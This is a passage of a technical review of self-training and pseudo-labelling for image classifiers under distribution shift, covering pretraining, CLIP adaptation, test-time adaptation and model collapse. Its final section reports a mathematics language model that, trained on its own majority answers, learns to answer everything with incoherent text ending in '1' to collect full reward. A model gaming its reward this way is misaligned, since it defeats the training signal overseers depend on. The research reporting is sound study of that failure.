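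The experiments covered four image datasets: birds whose background usually matches their type, faces whose age usually matches their gender, objects with typical backgrounds, and cats and dogs in indoor and outdoor scenes. The team paired five pretrained networks as teachers and students and trained only their final layers. When the teacher's training data and the unlabelled data both had the original skew, with a minority share between 0 and 5%, students beat their teachers on all four datasets. Adding minority images to the unlabelled data reduced that lead, but it helped students whose teacher had learned from balanced data.

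This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues, who recommend large, diverse unlabelled datasets as a remedy for spurious features. One difference is that their classifier relabels the images after every step, so an early improvement leads to better labels, while the weak teacher labels everything only once. However, relabelling helps only if the initial classifier is good, as the fall from 72% to 67% shows.

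As a remedy, the team retrained each student on the examples with its most confident predictions, using a loss that gives less weight to pseudo-labels to which the student assigns low probability. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons, by a relative 4% to 12% depending on the dataset. Accuracy on the worst-served group also improved on the three datasets where the team could measure it. With a biased teacher and balanced unlabelled data, the selection works partly by discarding minority images, which brings the mix closer to the teacher's training data. This may be a drawback if those images were collected to help the minority group.

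### Which assumptions can be checked

Liu, Wang and Long (2021), in *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation*, measured how pseudo-labels behave on VisDA's shift from renderings to photographs. They compared the class proportions of the pseudo-labels with the true ones. If the true split is 50/50 and the pseudo-labels split 76/24, at least 26% of them must be wrong. On VisDA this minimum stayed at about 26% throughout training, even as the actual error rate fell. Four of the twelve classes hardly appeared among the source-only classifier's pseudo-labels. Most images in such a class are mislabelled, so they have too few correctly labelled neighbours to correct them. Confidence was also less reliable under the shift. A correct pseudo-label had higher confidence than a wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 89% without a shift.

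Those measurements need target labels, but Liu and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't. They train a second classifier on the target pseudo-labels alone and test it on the labelled source data. If the pseudo-labels are mostly nonsense, it should do badly. Their method, Cycle Self-Training, adjusts the network's features so that this second classifier does well, and it beat earlier methods on 23 of 25 tasks. However, the check can miss bad pseudo-labels. If the first classifier labels digits by colour, the second learns colour too, and it will score very well on source data where colour matches the label 97% of the time.

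For gradual shifts, knowing when and how the data were produced is more useful than statistics. The digit mixtures changed by only a twentieth per stage, and they could have passed a test that compared successive batches. A hospital that knows its stain fades or darkens slowly has better grounds for self-training in stages.

Measuring starting accuracy takes relatively few labelled images. With 200 randomly chosen target images, the standard error is about 3 points, small enough to distinguish the coloured-digit classifier that started at 82% from the one at 72%. It is harder to know how accurate a classifier needs to be, since the threshold for a new task could be anywhere. The same sample can also give a rough estimate of the minority share if each image's group is recorded.

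Expansion is the hardest assumption to verify. Wei and colleagues needed an image generator and known classes to check it even approximately. A small labelled sample can at least reveal an obvious failure. If nearly all the images most similar to a known mistake have the same wrong pseudo-label, more self-training will probably reinforce that error.

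## Self-training on top of pretrained features

A classifier trained from random weights has learned only from its labelled source images, so unlabelled data can add a lot. Most people now start from a network pretrained on other images, and its features may already be good enough that self-training adds little.

### Pretraining first, then FixMatch

Contrastive pretraining is one way to learn good features without labels. It makes two altered copies of each image, such as different crops, and trains the network to give them similar features while keeping the features of different images apart. SwAV does this by describing each copy by how closely its features match a set of learned reference points, then training the network to predict one copy's description from the other copy. A classifier is then added on top of the pretrained network, and the network is trained on labelled source images.

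Garg and colleagues compared contrastive pretraining and FixMatch, separately and together, on eight distribution shifts. All the networks started from random weights, and the source-only classifier used strong augmentation. Pretraining used unlabelled source and target images, and FixMatch then reused them. The figures are target accuracies.

| Dataset | Source-only | FixMatch | Pretraining | Both |
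|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 60.3% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 82.2% |
| Nonliving26 | 45.5% | 56.8% | 57.0% | 62.2% |
| Entity13 | 68.3% | 77.9% | 76.6% | 81.8% |
| Entity30 | 55.8% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 72.0% |
| FMoW | 56.5% | 56.8% | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| VisDA | 20.9% | 38.0% | 63.5% | 70.1% |
| Officehome | 9.5% | 10.5% | 22.6% | 27.1% |
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | 74.3% | 78.2% | 77.5% | 79.9% |
| Average | 48.90% | 56.98% | 62.39% | 67.59% |

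(CINIC-10 contains ImageNet photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes, shrunk to the same size.)

FixMatch alone gained 8.1 points on average, with gains ranging from 0.3 points on FMoW to 17.1 on VisDA. On top of pretraining, it added an average of 5.2 points, with a range of 2.4 to 8.1. Pretraining increased FixMatch's contribution on the two datasets where it had helped least, from 0.3 to 3.5 points on FMoW and from 1.0 to 4.5 on Officehome, but reduced it on the other six.

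The gains of about 10 points on Entity13 and Entity30 are surprising because RLSbench found almost no gain on either dataset. The way RLSbench averages its results probably explains part of the difference. These gains mean that FixMatch can help with new subtypes even without contrastive pretraining, so SwAV pretraining can't be the whole reason for the large gain Cai and colleagues found on Entity30.

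Without a distribution shift, adding self-training to pretrained features helped little. Garg's team kept the labels for a tenth of each source dataset and used all of its images as unlabelled data, so both came from the same distribution. FixMatch added about 4.9 points to the accuracy of a network without pretraining, but raised the pretrained network's average only from 79.27% to 80.06%.

The choice of pretraining images also mattered. With pretraining on source images alone, average target accuracy was about 54%, and FixMatch raised it to about 60%. On VisDA, adding the target photographs to the pretraining data raised accuracy from 33% to 63% before any self-training. Much of the benefit of pretraining in the table therefore comes from unlabelled target data, which a downloaded network may never have been trained on.

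### Better features, then a better classifier

Garg and colleagues explain the combined gain with their model of one useful feature and one spurious one. In their main example, the useful feature is centred on $+\gamma$ or $-\gamma$ depending on the label, with $\gamma=0.5$. The spurious feature consists of $d=20$ numbers that all match the label in the source but are random noise with standard deviation $\sigma=1$ in the target. The source-only classifier puts a weight of 0.5 on the useful feature and $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$ on the spurious one. Its accuracy on the target is

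$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma\sqrt d}\right)=\Phi(0.056)\approx52\%,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Pseudo-labels from this classifier are mostly noise, and self-training on them increases its reliance on the spurious feature.

Contrastive pretraining gives self-training a better starting point. In the model, its augmentation multiplies every input number by a separate random factor between 0 and 1. Pretraining then favours combinations of inputs that differ a lot between images but little between altered copies of one image. The sum of the 20 spurious numbers is fairly stable under this scaling in the source, where they match one another, but much less stable in the target, where they are independent. Pretraining on both distributions therefore strengthens the useful feature relative to the spurious one, but a classifier trained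 on source labels still uses the spurious one.

Suppose pretraining makes the useful part of a typical target score as large as the standard deviation of the noise. Accuracy is then $\Phi(1)\approx84\%$, so most pseudo-labels are correct and self-training can reduce the spurious weight, as in the theorem on shape and colour. In the simulations, pretraining followed by self-training reached near-perfect target accuracy, while self-training from the source-only classifier stayed near chance.

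Without a shift, self-training has less to correct, because the labelled examples come from the same distribution the classifier will be used on. If a spurious feature is noise in those examples, the classifier is unlikely to rely on it.

The proofs cover linear features and unlimited unlabelled data, so Garg and colleagues also checked whether contrastive pretraining and self-training play the same separate roles in real networks. They froze each network's features and trained two linear classifiers on them, one with source labels and one with target labels. The classifier trained on target labels shows roughly the best target accuracy a linear classifier could reach with those features. Its average accuracy was about 14 points higher with contrastive pretraining than without, and self-training changed it little. Self-training instead improved the target accuracy of the classifier trained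 on source labels.

That fits their explanation well, at least on average. But self-training can still harm a network that starts with good features. In the simulated task, when self-training updated a deep network's pretrained features without augmentation, accuracy fell by more than 10 points because the network fitted confident but wrong pseudo-labels.

### Stronger networks leave less to gain

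*UDA-Bench* (Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker, 2024) compared adaptation methods on several networks of similar size, all pretrained on ImageNet. The methods included AdaMatch, which relies on pseudo-labels, and others that don't.

On DomainNet's shift from photographs to clip art, a source-only ResNet-50 scored 44.9%, while a source-only Swin, a newer type of network, scored 55.5%. The largest gain from adaptation was about 9 points (20% in relative terms) with ResNet-50, but only about 4 points (7%) with Swin. Even without adaptation, Swin beat the 54.5% that the best earlier method had reached with ResNet-50.

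More unlabelled images would not have made up for this, since accuracy with a quarter of the target images was usually within a point of accuracy with all of them. But switching the pretraining collection from ImageNet to the more suitable nature photographs of iNaturalist raised source-only accuracy on drawings of birds from 50.2% to 58.8%. The gain from MemSAC, a method that trains for consistency between similar examples, fell from 12.7 points to 8.6, though its final accuracy was higher than with ImageNet.

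In semi-supervised learning, the gain can vanish altogether. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, started from CLIP and DINOv2, two vision networks pretrained on very large collections. They chose six tasks on which the frozen features did poorly:

- recognising textures, scenes and types of land in satellite images
- grading eye disease in retinal photographs
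- counting objects in synthetic scenes
- judging depth in driving scenes

Each task had two versions with different numbers of labels, from one to 80 per class.

In average accuracy over the 12 versions, fine-tuning all the weights on these few labels matched or beat methods such as FixMatch that also used the unlabelled images. Zhang and colleagues suspected that noisy pseudo-labels were damaging the pretrained features, so they restricted the updates to a few parameters. They used LoRA, which learns small corrections to the existing weights, and AdaptFormer, which inserts small trainable modules. Both raised the average accuracy of the semi-supervised methods, but also that of labels-only training.

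| Network and fine-tuning | Labels only | FixMatch | SoftMatch | Own pseudo-labels | Pooled pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LoRA | 55.7% | 53.7% | 59.7% | 54.7% | 60.5% |
| CLIP, AdaptFormer | 55.6% | 53.7% | 56.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| DINOv2, LoRA | 56.0% | 47.6% | 50.2% | 52.9% | 61.2% |
| DINOv2, AdaptFormer | 51.6% | 47.7% | 48.5% | 52.5% | 61.5% |

FixMatch scored below labels-only training in every row. SoftMatch, which replaces the fixed confidence threshold with a gradual weighting, on average scored higher than labels-only training with CLIP and lower with DINOv2, but the results varied widely between tasks. With CLIP and LoRA, SoftMatch raised accuracy on satellite images from 59.5% to 78.7% with one label per class. With DINOv2 and LoRA, it lowered accuracy on driving scenes from 71.7% to 27.9% with ten labels per class.

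On three tasks where SoftMatch had done worse than labels-only training, it still did worse when it started from a better classifier, a DINOv2 model already fine-tuned on the labels. On textures, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 63.5% after SoftMatch training.

They address this by pooling pseudo-labels from several models. Fine-tuning both networks with both techniques gives four models, and each casts one vote per image. If three vote for one class and one for another, the pseudo-label is 75% the first class and 25% the second. Voting works better here than averaging probabilities, because some models are systematically more confident than others and would dominate the average. A fresh copy of one network then trains on all the pooled labels, with no confidence threshold.

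Training on pooled pseudo-labels beats training on labelled data alone by about 5 to 10 points. Part of this gain comes from combining two networks, since a CLIP student also learns from DINOv2's predictions. A vote among the four models, each trained only on labelled data, would be a stricter baseline than any one of them.

The study tests scarce labels more than distribution shift, because each task's labelled and unlabelled images come from the same dataset. Its results agree with Garg and colleagues' finding that self-training on top of pretraining gives a tiny gain when there is no shift. They don't show how much the same networks would gain on slides from a new hospital.

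### Image-text models without a source dataset

CLIP can also classify images without any labelled examples from the task. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a poodle", and CLIP chooses the description whose features are closest to the image's. There is no source-only classifier in this case, so researchers measure gains from self-training against the unadapted model, usually called zero-shot CLIP.

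It's also unclear what counts as a shift. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) notes that CLIP's training images come from so many sources that they may already cover the target domain. Class proportions can still differ, so the method estimates them for the target and reweights CLIP's predictions, leaving the model itself unchanged.

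Zero-shot CLIP does very well on the usual domain-adaptation datasets. *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025), a survey, lists one common version at 82.4% on Officehome and 88.9% on VisDA. DAMP, one of the better adaptation methods, reached 87.1% and 90.9%. On DomainNet, DAMP raised accuracy from 56.2% to 63.2%, but CMKD, which beat DAMP on Officehome, fell to 53.9%.

These methods also train on labelled source images, which seem to matter little. On Office-Home's product pictures, DAMP scored between 94.0% and 94.2% whether the source was art, clip art or ordinary photographs. The survey attributes such similar scores to heavy reliance on CLIP's pseudo-labels.

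Other methods use only unlabelled target images and class names. *Progressive Subset Selection and Cascaded Consistency for Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* starts with five pseudo-labels per class and increases the number to as many as 100. It also applies a FixMatch-style loss to all the images, with a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. It updates only the normalisation layers and the vectors that represent the classes, to protect the pretrained features. It uses the same settings for every dataset, so it needs no labelled validation images.

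Averaged over the six datasets, the gain changes with the starting model. ViT-B/16 divides images into smaller patches than ViT-B/32, and SigLIP is a later model related to CLIP.

| Starting model | Unadapted | Self-trained | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 64.1% | 71.0% | 6.9 | 19% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 67.0% | 72.6% | 5.6 | 17% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 80.4% | 4.7 | 19% |

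Self-training adds fewer points when the starting model is better, but it removes a similar share of the remaining errors each time. With SigLIP, gains on individual datasets ranged from 1.0 point on pets to 12.1 on CIFAR-100. These datasets test specialised categories and very small images more than a shift from one known domain to another.

Better class descriptions can account for part of a reported gain, much as augmentation did on the tumour images. *microCLIP* (Ali, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 68.68% over 13 datasets, compared with 61.34% for zero-shot CLIP. But the detailed class descriptions it uses, written by a language model, raise CLIP to 63.64% on their own, so adaptation adds only about 5.0 points of the 7.3-point gain. On ImageNet, adaptation adds only 0.2 points. Two earlier self-training methods in the same comparison, UPL and POUF, averaged slightly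 less than zero-shot CLIP.

microCLIP makes its pseudo-labels by averaging the scores of a fixed CLIP classifier and the model in training. On six of the datasets this gave 64.3%, compared with 62.8% for fixed pseudo-labels alone and 58.0% for continuously updated ones alone. Unadapted CLIP with the same descriptions averages 59.2% on those datasets, so self-training on continuously updated labels alone made it worse. The damage was greatest on aircraft models, where accuracy fell from 20.9% to 10.1%.

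### When a better starting model turns a gain into a loss

*No Labels Needed* (2025) found that a self-training cycle with a small version of CLIP improved on its initial pseudo-labels in eight of ten datasets. With a stronger version, the cycle lowered accuracy on some datasets, including ImageNet. The paper attributes these drops to overfitting and confirmation bias.

A larger comparison suggests that this can happen to many methods at once. In *Unsupervised Long-Tailed Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) adapted CLIP to unlabelled data in which some classes were much more common than others. They compared their own method, MARS, with seven earlier ones, most of them based on pseudo-labels. OpenCLIP has the same architecture as the original CLIP but different training data, and it starts out more accurate. The results are averages over four datasets (two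 of satellite images, one of flowers and one of pets), with the most common class about 20 times as common as the rarest.

| Method | Original CLIP | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 58.8% | 69.4% |
| FPL | 64.9% | 66.1% |
| CPL | 67.2% | 68.8% |
| CAP | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| microCLIP | 68.4% | 70.1% |
| MARS | 74.6% | 80.2% |

FPL trains on a few confident images per class, CPL gives each image a set of candidate labels, and CAP encourages balanced predictions. All three methods improved the original CLIP and made OpenCLIP worse. Their final accuracies are similar for both models, so the gain or loss depends mostly on the model's starting accuracy. The satellite dataset EuroSAT contributes a lot to the difference in starting accuracy, since the original CLIP scored 32.9% on it and OpenCLIP scored 51.7%.

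The uneven class sizes made the task harder. On all nine of the study's datasets, with the original CLIP, four of the seven earlier methods did worse than the unadapted model when the most common class was about 50 times as common as the rarest. Many of these methods assume that classes are equally common, so they wrongly assign images from common classes to rare ones. On one of the satellite datasets, zero-shot CLIP made this error on 428 images, and CLIP adapted with CPL made it on 1,060.

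MARS keeps a fixed copy of the original model as a check. For example, if adaptation raises the probability that a beach photograph shows sea ice, MARS compares the photograph with the average features of the images that the fixed model labelled "beach" and "sea ice". If the photograph is closer to the beach average, MARS reverses part of the increase before training on the label. In the satellite test, this step reduced the number of misassigned common-class images to 392, slightly below zero-shot CLIP's total.

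The list of class names can also be incomplete. Qin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation*, found that adapting with only some of the names biases the model towards those classes and makes it worse at recognising the omitted ones. If the new hospital's slides include inflamed tissue but the list has only "tumour" and "normal", self-training can weaken any ability CLIP had to recognise inflammation from its name.

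## Adapting a model after deployment, and how it collapses

A hospital that buys a tumour classifier may receive only the trained network. Privacy rules can prevent the developer from sharing the training images, which came from other hospitals, and the hospital may lack the computing power to train on them. Test-time adaptation therefore uses no source data and adjusts the network to the unlabelled images it receives in use. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) class it as a kind of test-time learning, which changes the model. They contrast this with methods that use more computation to produce an answer, usually without a lasting change to the model.

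Losing the source data also removes a safeguard against collapse. FixMatch and Noisy Student train on labelled source images alongside the pseudo-labelled ones, so a network that predicted "normal" for every patch would have a high loss on the labelled tumours. In the simplest forms of test-time adaptation, the loss does not penalise such a network.

### TENT

The standard method is TENT, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, built around the entropy of the network's predictions,

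$$H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. For each batch of incoming images, TENT does the following.

1. Recompute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every normalisation layer from the current batch, replacing the values from the source data.
2. Predict the labels.
3. Compute how the average entropy of these predictions depends on each normalisation layer's scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, which turn an input $x$ into $\gamma(x-\mu)/\sigma+\beta$.
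4. Change $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly to lower the entropy. The change takes effect from the next batch.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Wang and colleagues did not update the other weights because those weights are the only remaining record of the source data.

On the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10, TENT reduced the unadapted network's error from 40.8% to 14.3%. Most of that improvement came from the first step, recomputing the statistics, which involves no self-training and reduced the error to 17.3% by itself. Entropy minimisation contributed the remaining 3.0 points. It contributed 5.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 5.9 on ImageNet-C, where recomputing the statistics alone gave an error of 49.9%.

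TENT can also make a network worse. It raised the error of a classifier trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) from 71.3% to 79.8% when adapting it to photographed house numbers (SVHN). A method that trained on both datasets together reached 38.7% error on that shift. The opposite shift is much easier, and there TENT cut error from 18.2% to 8.2%.

### How entropy and pseudo-labels are related

Rusak, Schneider and colleagues compared TENT's loss with several kinds of pseudo-label in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*. They write all but one of the losses as

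$$\ell(x)=-\sum_j \sigma_j\!\left(\frac{f^t(x)}{\tau_t}\right)\log\sigma_j\!\left(\frac{f^s(x)}{\tau_s}\right).$$

Here $f^t$ and $f^s$ are the logits of the teacher and the student, and $\sigma_j$ converts logits into the probability of class $j$. The temperatures $\tau_t$ and $\tau_s$ control how sharp the probabilities are.

- **Hard pseudo-labels** result when $\tau_t$ goes to zero, since all of the teacher's probability then moves to its top class.
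- **Soft pseudo-labels** keep $\tau_t=1$ and treat the teacher's output as a constant.
- **Entropy minimisation** uses one network as both teacher and student, with both temperatures at 1, and lets training change both factors in the formula.

Entropy minimisation is soft pseudo-labelling in which the teacher is always the current student and the gradient also passes through the labels. If the labels were held fixed, there would be no training signal, because the student's predictions would already match them.

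The remaining loss, robust pseudo-labelling, uses the teacher's top class $i$ but replaces cross-entropy with

$$\ell_{\text{robust}}(x,i)=\frac{1-p_i^{\,q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1,$$

where $p_i$ is the student's probability for that class. As $q$ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. A larger $q$ limits how much a doubtful label can influence training. The following table shows how strongly each loss pushes a two-class network towards its current answer, measured by the slope of the loss in the difference between the two logits.

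| Probability of the top class | Hard label | Robust, $q=0.8$ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Hard labels produce the largest gradients on the images the network is least sure about. Entropy minimisation produces very small gradients on those images and its largest on moderately confident predictions. The robust loss differs more from hard labels when there are many classes. For example, if the top one of 1,000 classes has a probability of only 5%, the gradient on its logit has a magnitude of 0.95 with a hard label and 0.09 with the robust loss.

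Robust pseudo-labels make a confidence threshold unnecessary. On four corruptions set aside for tuning, a ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 69.5 before adaptation. Robust pseudo-labels lowered it to 49.7 without a threshold and 51.8 with a threshold of 0.9. Ordinary hard labels did better with a threshold of 0.5 (51.9) than without one (53.8), and soft labels lowered the error only to 60.1.

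### Adapting the largest Noisy Student model

Rusak's team then adapted the EfficientNet-L2 network that Noisy Student had produced. They tested it on the two familiar test sets and on ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Lower scores are better on all three.

| Test set | Unadapted | Entropy | Robust pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
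| ImageNet-C, mean corruption error | 28.3 | 23.0 | 22.0 |
| ImageNet-R, top-1 error | 23.5% | 19.7% | 17.4% |
| ImageNet-A, top-1 error | 16.5% | 15.5% | 14.8% |

Self-training on the target images thus improved a network that had already gone through three rounds of self-training on other photographs. But the team adapted the network to each test set separately, so no single network achieved all three results. On ImageNet-C, they used a separate copy for each combination of corruption and severity. In deployment, a camera's images don't come with labels showing when the conditions have changed, for example from fog to snow.

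Adapting a ResNet-50 to the most severe corruptions with robust pseudo-labels also lowered its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, from 74.2% to an average of 69.8%. Its confidence became less reliable, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ImageNet-C growing from 2.3 points to 10.6.

Noisy Student got worse after adaptation on two of DomainNet's six styles. Its error fell from 45.0% to 37.9% on clip art and from 56.4% to 51.5% on sketches, but rose from 77.9% to 94.3% on infographics and from 98.4% to 99.4% on quick doodles. The researchers suspect that the high starting error produced poor pseudo-labels. That can't be the whole explanation, because an ordinary ResNet-50's error on infographics started higher, at 89.6%, and still fell to 85.1%.

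The kind of mistake may matter as much as the number of mistakes. The team found that ResNet-50 often labelled infographics "website" and sketches "envelope". When thousands of images share one wrong label, few of their neighbours have a different label that could help correct it.

### Two shortcuts to low entropy

Entropy can fall without any improvement in the answers. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSiam*, describe two shortcuts.

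One way to lower entropy without improving accuracy is to inflate the logits. If the "tumour" logit exceeds the "normal" logit by 1, the predicted probability of tumour is 73% and the entropy is 0.58. Multiplying all logits by five raises the probability to 99.3% and lowers the entropy to 0.04, without changing any patch's predicted label. Increasing a scale parameter late in the network can have this effect. The classifier is as accurate as before, but its predicted probabilities no longer reflect how often it is right.

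The other shortcut is to move all predictions to one class, which ends in collapse. A large enough shift towards "normal" makes the network predict that class with near-total confidence for every patch, so the entropy is close to zero whatever the patches show.

In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) traced the process by training tumour classifiers on patches from one hospital in the Camelyon17 data and adapting them to another. About half of the patches from each target hospital in this table show tumours.

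| Source and target hospital | Called "normal" before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| 2 to 5 | 85.0% | 100% |

Moderate bias corrected itself, while severe bias grew until the classifier found no tumours. Bias also grew on ImageNet photographs under heavy fog. The network labelled 25.5% of them "geyser" before adaptation and 99.3% afterwards, although that class makes up 0.2% of the images.

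Nielen and colleagues attribute this to where the classes lie relative to the decision boundary, which TENT leaves fixed. In the second hospital pair, the change of stain has already moved more than half of the tumour patches across the boundary, where they mix with normal ones. Entropy minimisation tightens the group on each side, whatever classes it contains. In a batch of 32 patches, about 27 push the shared scales and shifts towards "normal" and 5 towards "tumour", so more tumour patches cross over and the next batch is even more lopsided.

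The average score can hide this collapse. Across all pairs of hospitals, TENT raised a ResNet's mean balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on tumours and on normal tissue) from 87.4% to 87.9%. But on a substantial fraction of the pairs, balanced accuracy fell to about 50%, the score of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

### Small batches, ordered streams and long runs

Wang and colleagues had already noted that minimising the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the class the model already ranks highest. They relied on the batch to prevent this, since the same scales and shifts have to suit every image in it. That protection weakens when images arrive one at a time or in class order, as when a hospital processes a long run of healthy slides and then a run of cancerous ones.

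Chen and colleagues tested both situations on the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions, and also did one long run on 750,000 images with all 15 corruptions mixed together. DeYO is a filtering method that adapts only to images whose predictions seem reliable, and ZeroSiam is their own method. The figures are accuracies averaged over the corruptions.

| Network and stream | Unadapted | TENT | DeYO | ZeroSiam |
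|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, one image at a time | 30.6% | 21.5% | 44.4% | 51.8% |
| ResNet-50, class order | 30.6% | 22.0% | 43.9% | 51.6% |
| ResNet-50, long mixed run | 30.6% | 13.4% | 38.6% | 40.4% |
| ViT-Base, one image at a time | 29.9% | 47.7% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| ViT-Base, class order | 29.9% | 47.3% | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| ViT-Base, long mixed run | 29.9% | 16.5% | 59.4% | 57.1% |
| Swin-Tiny, long mixed run | 31.3% | 6.7% | 29.0% | 39.3% |

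TENT did worst in the long mixed run, where it lost accuracy with all five networks tested. In the other two streams, its effect depended on the network. ViT-Base gained more than 17 points, while ResNet-50 lost about 9, although their starting accuracies were within a point of each other.

These losses also depend on the settings. Nielen and colleagues ran TENT on the same kinds of stream with the same type of ResNet-50 and found almost no change from the unadapted model's 31.4%: 30.8% with single images, 30.3% in class order and 32.1% in the mixed run. For ViT-Base, they too found a loss in the mixed run, from 39.8% to 33.1%.

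The learning rate can determine whether a model collapses during adaptation. In Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, TENT had an average error of 67.5% at its best learning rate on a stream of successive corruptions. At rates 320 and 600 times higher, all three runs collapsed, with average errors of 88.3% and 95.9%. After adapting at the higher of these two rates, the network also misclassified 99.6% of uncorrupted photographs. Nobody would knowingly choose such rates, but the best rate for a new hospital is unknown in advance.

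Amar and Lindenbaum track collapse with the effective number of classes, which is the exponential of the entropy of the average prediction over a recent window. An even split between two classes gives 2, an 85/15 split gives 1.5, and a single class gives 1. The measure needs no labels, and in their experiments error tended to rise as it fell. However, it can also fall because the mix of classes has changed, as when a hospital has a week of healthy patients, so a low value alone doesn't show that the classifier is collapsing.

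### Resetting and filtering

Resetting the network to its original weights undoes accumulated damage. Nielen's experiments offer some indirect evidence for this. TENT with ViT-Base scored 51.9% when each corruption started from a fresh copy of the network and 33.1% in the long mixed run, though mixing the corruptions may itself have made the task harder. A reset can't remove a bias that the original network already had, so the classifier that called 85% of patches "normal" would return to 85% and start to degrade in the same way again.

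Filtering removes some misleading images but does not prevent either shortcut, because giving every image the same answer still minimises the entropy of the images that remain. Amar and Lindenbaum tested EATA, which selects images by their entropy and by how much they differ from recent predictions. On a stream with changing dominant classes, none of three runs collapsed at a low learning rate, but four of eight collapsed at a rate 60 times higher. They had switched off EATA's penalty for moving too far from the original weights, so the complete method might have collapsed less often.

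Chen and colleagues devised a harsher test of filtering, in which they adapted each network only to images it had initially misclassified, then scored it on all the images. Average accuracy across five networks was 29.0% before adaptation, 21.7% with TENT, 29.8% with DeYO and 52.0% with ZeroSiam.

ZeroSiam's result is surprising because every initial pseudo-label was wrong. Rescaling the features may undo part of the corruption for all images at once, improving the labels as training continues. The method adds a small linear layer in front of the classifier and makes two predictions, one with the layer and one without it. Training lowers the entropy of the prediction made with the layer and penalises any difference between the two. Chen and colleagues argue that the simple layer learns the shortcuts first and that the penalty then discourages them. Even a fixed, random layer raised ViT-Base's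 accuracy on class-ordered streams from TENT's 47.3% to 60.7%, compared with 64.1% for a trained layer.

### Controlling the predicted class proportions

Nielen and colleagues directly correct the larger class's greater influence by dividing each image's entropy by the number of classes times the current share of its predicted class. When the model labels 85% of patches "normal", each of those patches gets a weight of $1/(2\times0.85)\approx0.59$ and each "tumour" patch gets $1/(2\times0.15)\approx3.3$, so the two groups have equal total weight. Average balanced accuracy on the tumour patches rose to 96.5%, and the model did not collapse on any of the hospital pairs.

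Those target sets were about half tumour, which suits a method that treats the predicted classes equally. The slides a hospital processes are mostly normal tissue, so the result may not hold there. The same weakness appeared when the data arrived in class order and the method estimated the class shares over a short period. ViT-Base then scored 42.2%, well below TENT's 53.0%. Averaging over a longer period raised this to 56.2%.

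Amar and Lindenbaum's method, SCALAR, changes the pseudo-labels instead of their weights. It keeps a queue of recent predictions and rescales them until each class has a chosen share of the total probability. If the target is equal shares and the queued predictions put 85% of their probability on "normal", one round of rescaling lowers a prediction of 80% normal to 41%, and one of 99% to 95%. AdaMatch's distribution alignment is similar, but it uses the source proportions as the target.

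They tested it on top of EATA in five passes through the corrupted images, with the same 50 of 1,000 classes dominating throughout. In a second test, they left out the other 950 classes entirely and used a lower learning rate.

| Stream | Method | Error, first pass | Error, fifth pass | Collapsed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 classes dominate | EATA | 58.1% | 78.6% | 1 of 3 |
| 50 classes dominate | With equal shares | 49.3% | 48.7% | 0 of 3 |
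| 50 classes dominate | With the true shares | 47.9% | 43.3% | 0 of 3 |
| Only 50 classes appear | EATA | 51.2% | 44.2% | 0 of 2 |
| Only 50 classes appear | With equal shares | 51.6% | 48.7% | 0 of 2 |
| Only 50 classes appear | With the true shares | 51.8% | 42.6% | 0 of 2 |

Assuming equal class shares prevented collapse even though the assumption was badly wrong for these streams. But when adaptation was already stable, it reduced performance by 4.5 points by the fifth pass, because the model kept assigning probability to classes that weren't there. Using the true shares avoided this loss, but a deployed classifier would have to estimate them, and the usual correction for class proportions relies on error rates measured on source data.

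### Reasoning models trained on their own majority answers

Language models can collapse in much the same way. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the 2024 language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems without their answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. The most common final answer became the pseudo-label, and reinforcement learning rewarded the solutions that gave that answer.

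The most common answer is often correct even when most of the solutions are wrong. If 12 of the 32 solutions give the correct answer and no wrong answer occurs more than 5 times, the pseudo-label is correct even though only 38% of the solutions are. Training on such labels roughly doubled the model's accuracy on three competition tests. With two of the three training sets, it worked as well as training on the true answers.

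On the third set, 17,398 harder problems, the improvement was about three quarters of that from training with true answers. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while the model's self-assigned reward jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by "1". When all 32 solutions to a problem end in "1", the majority answer is also "1", so every solution earns the full reward.

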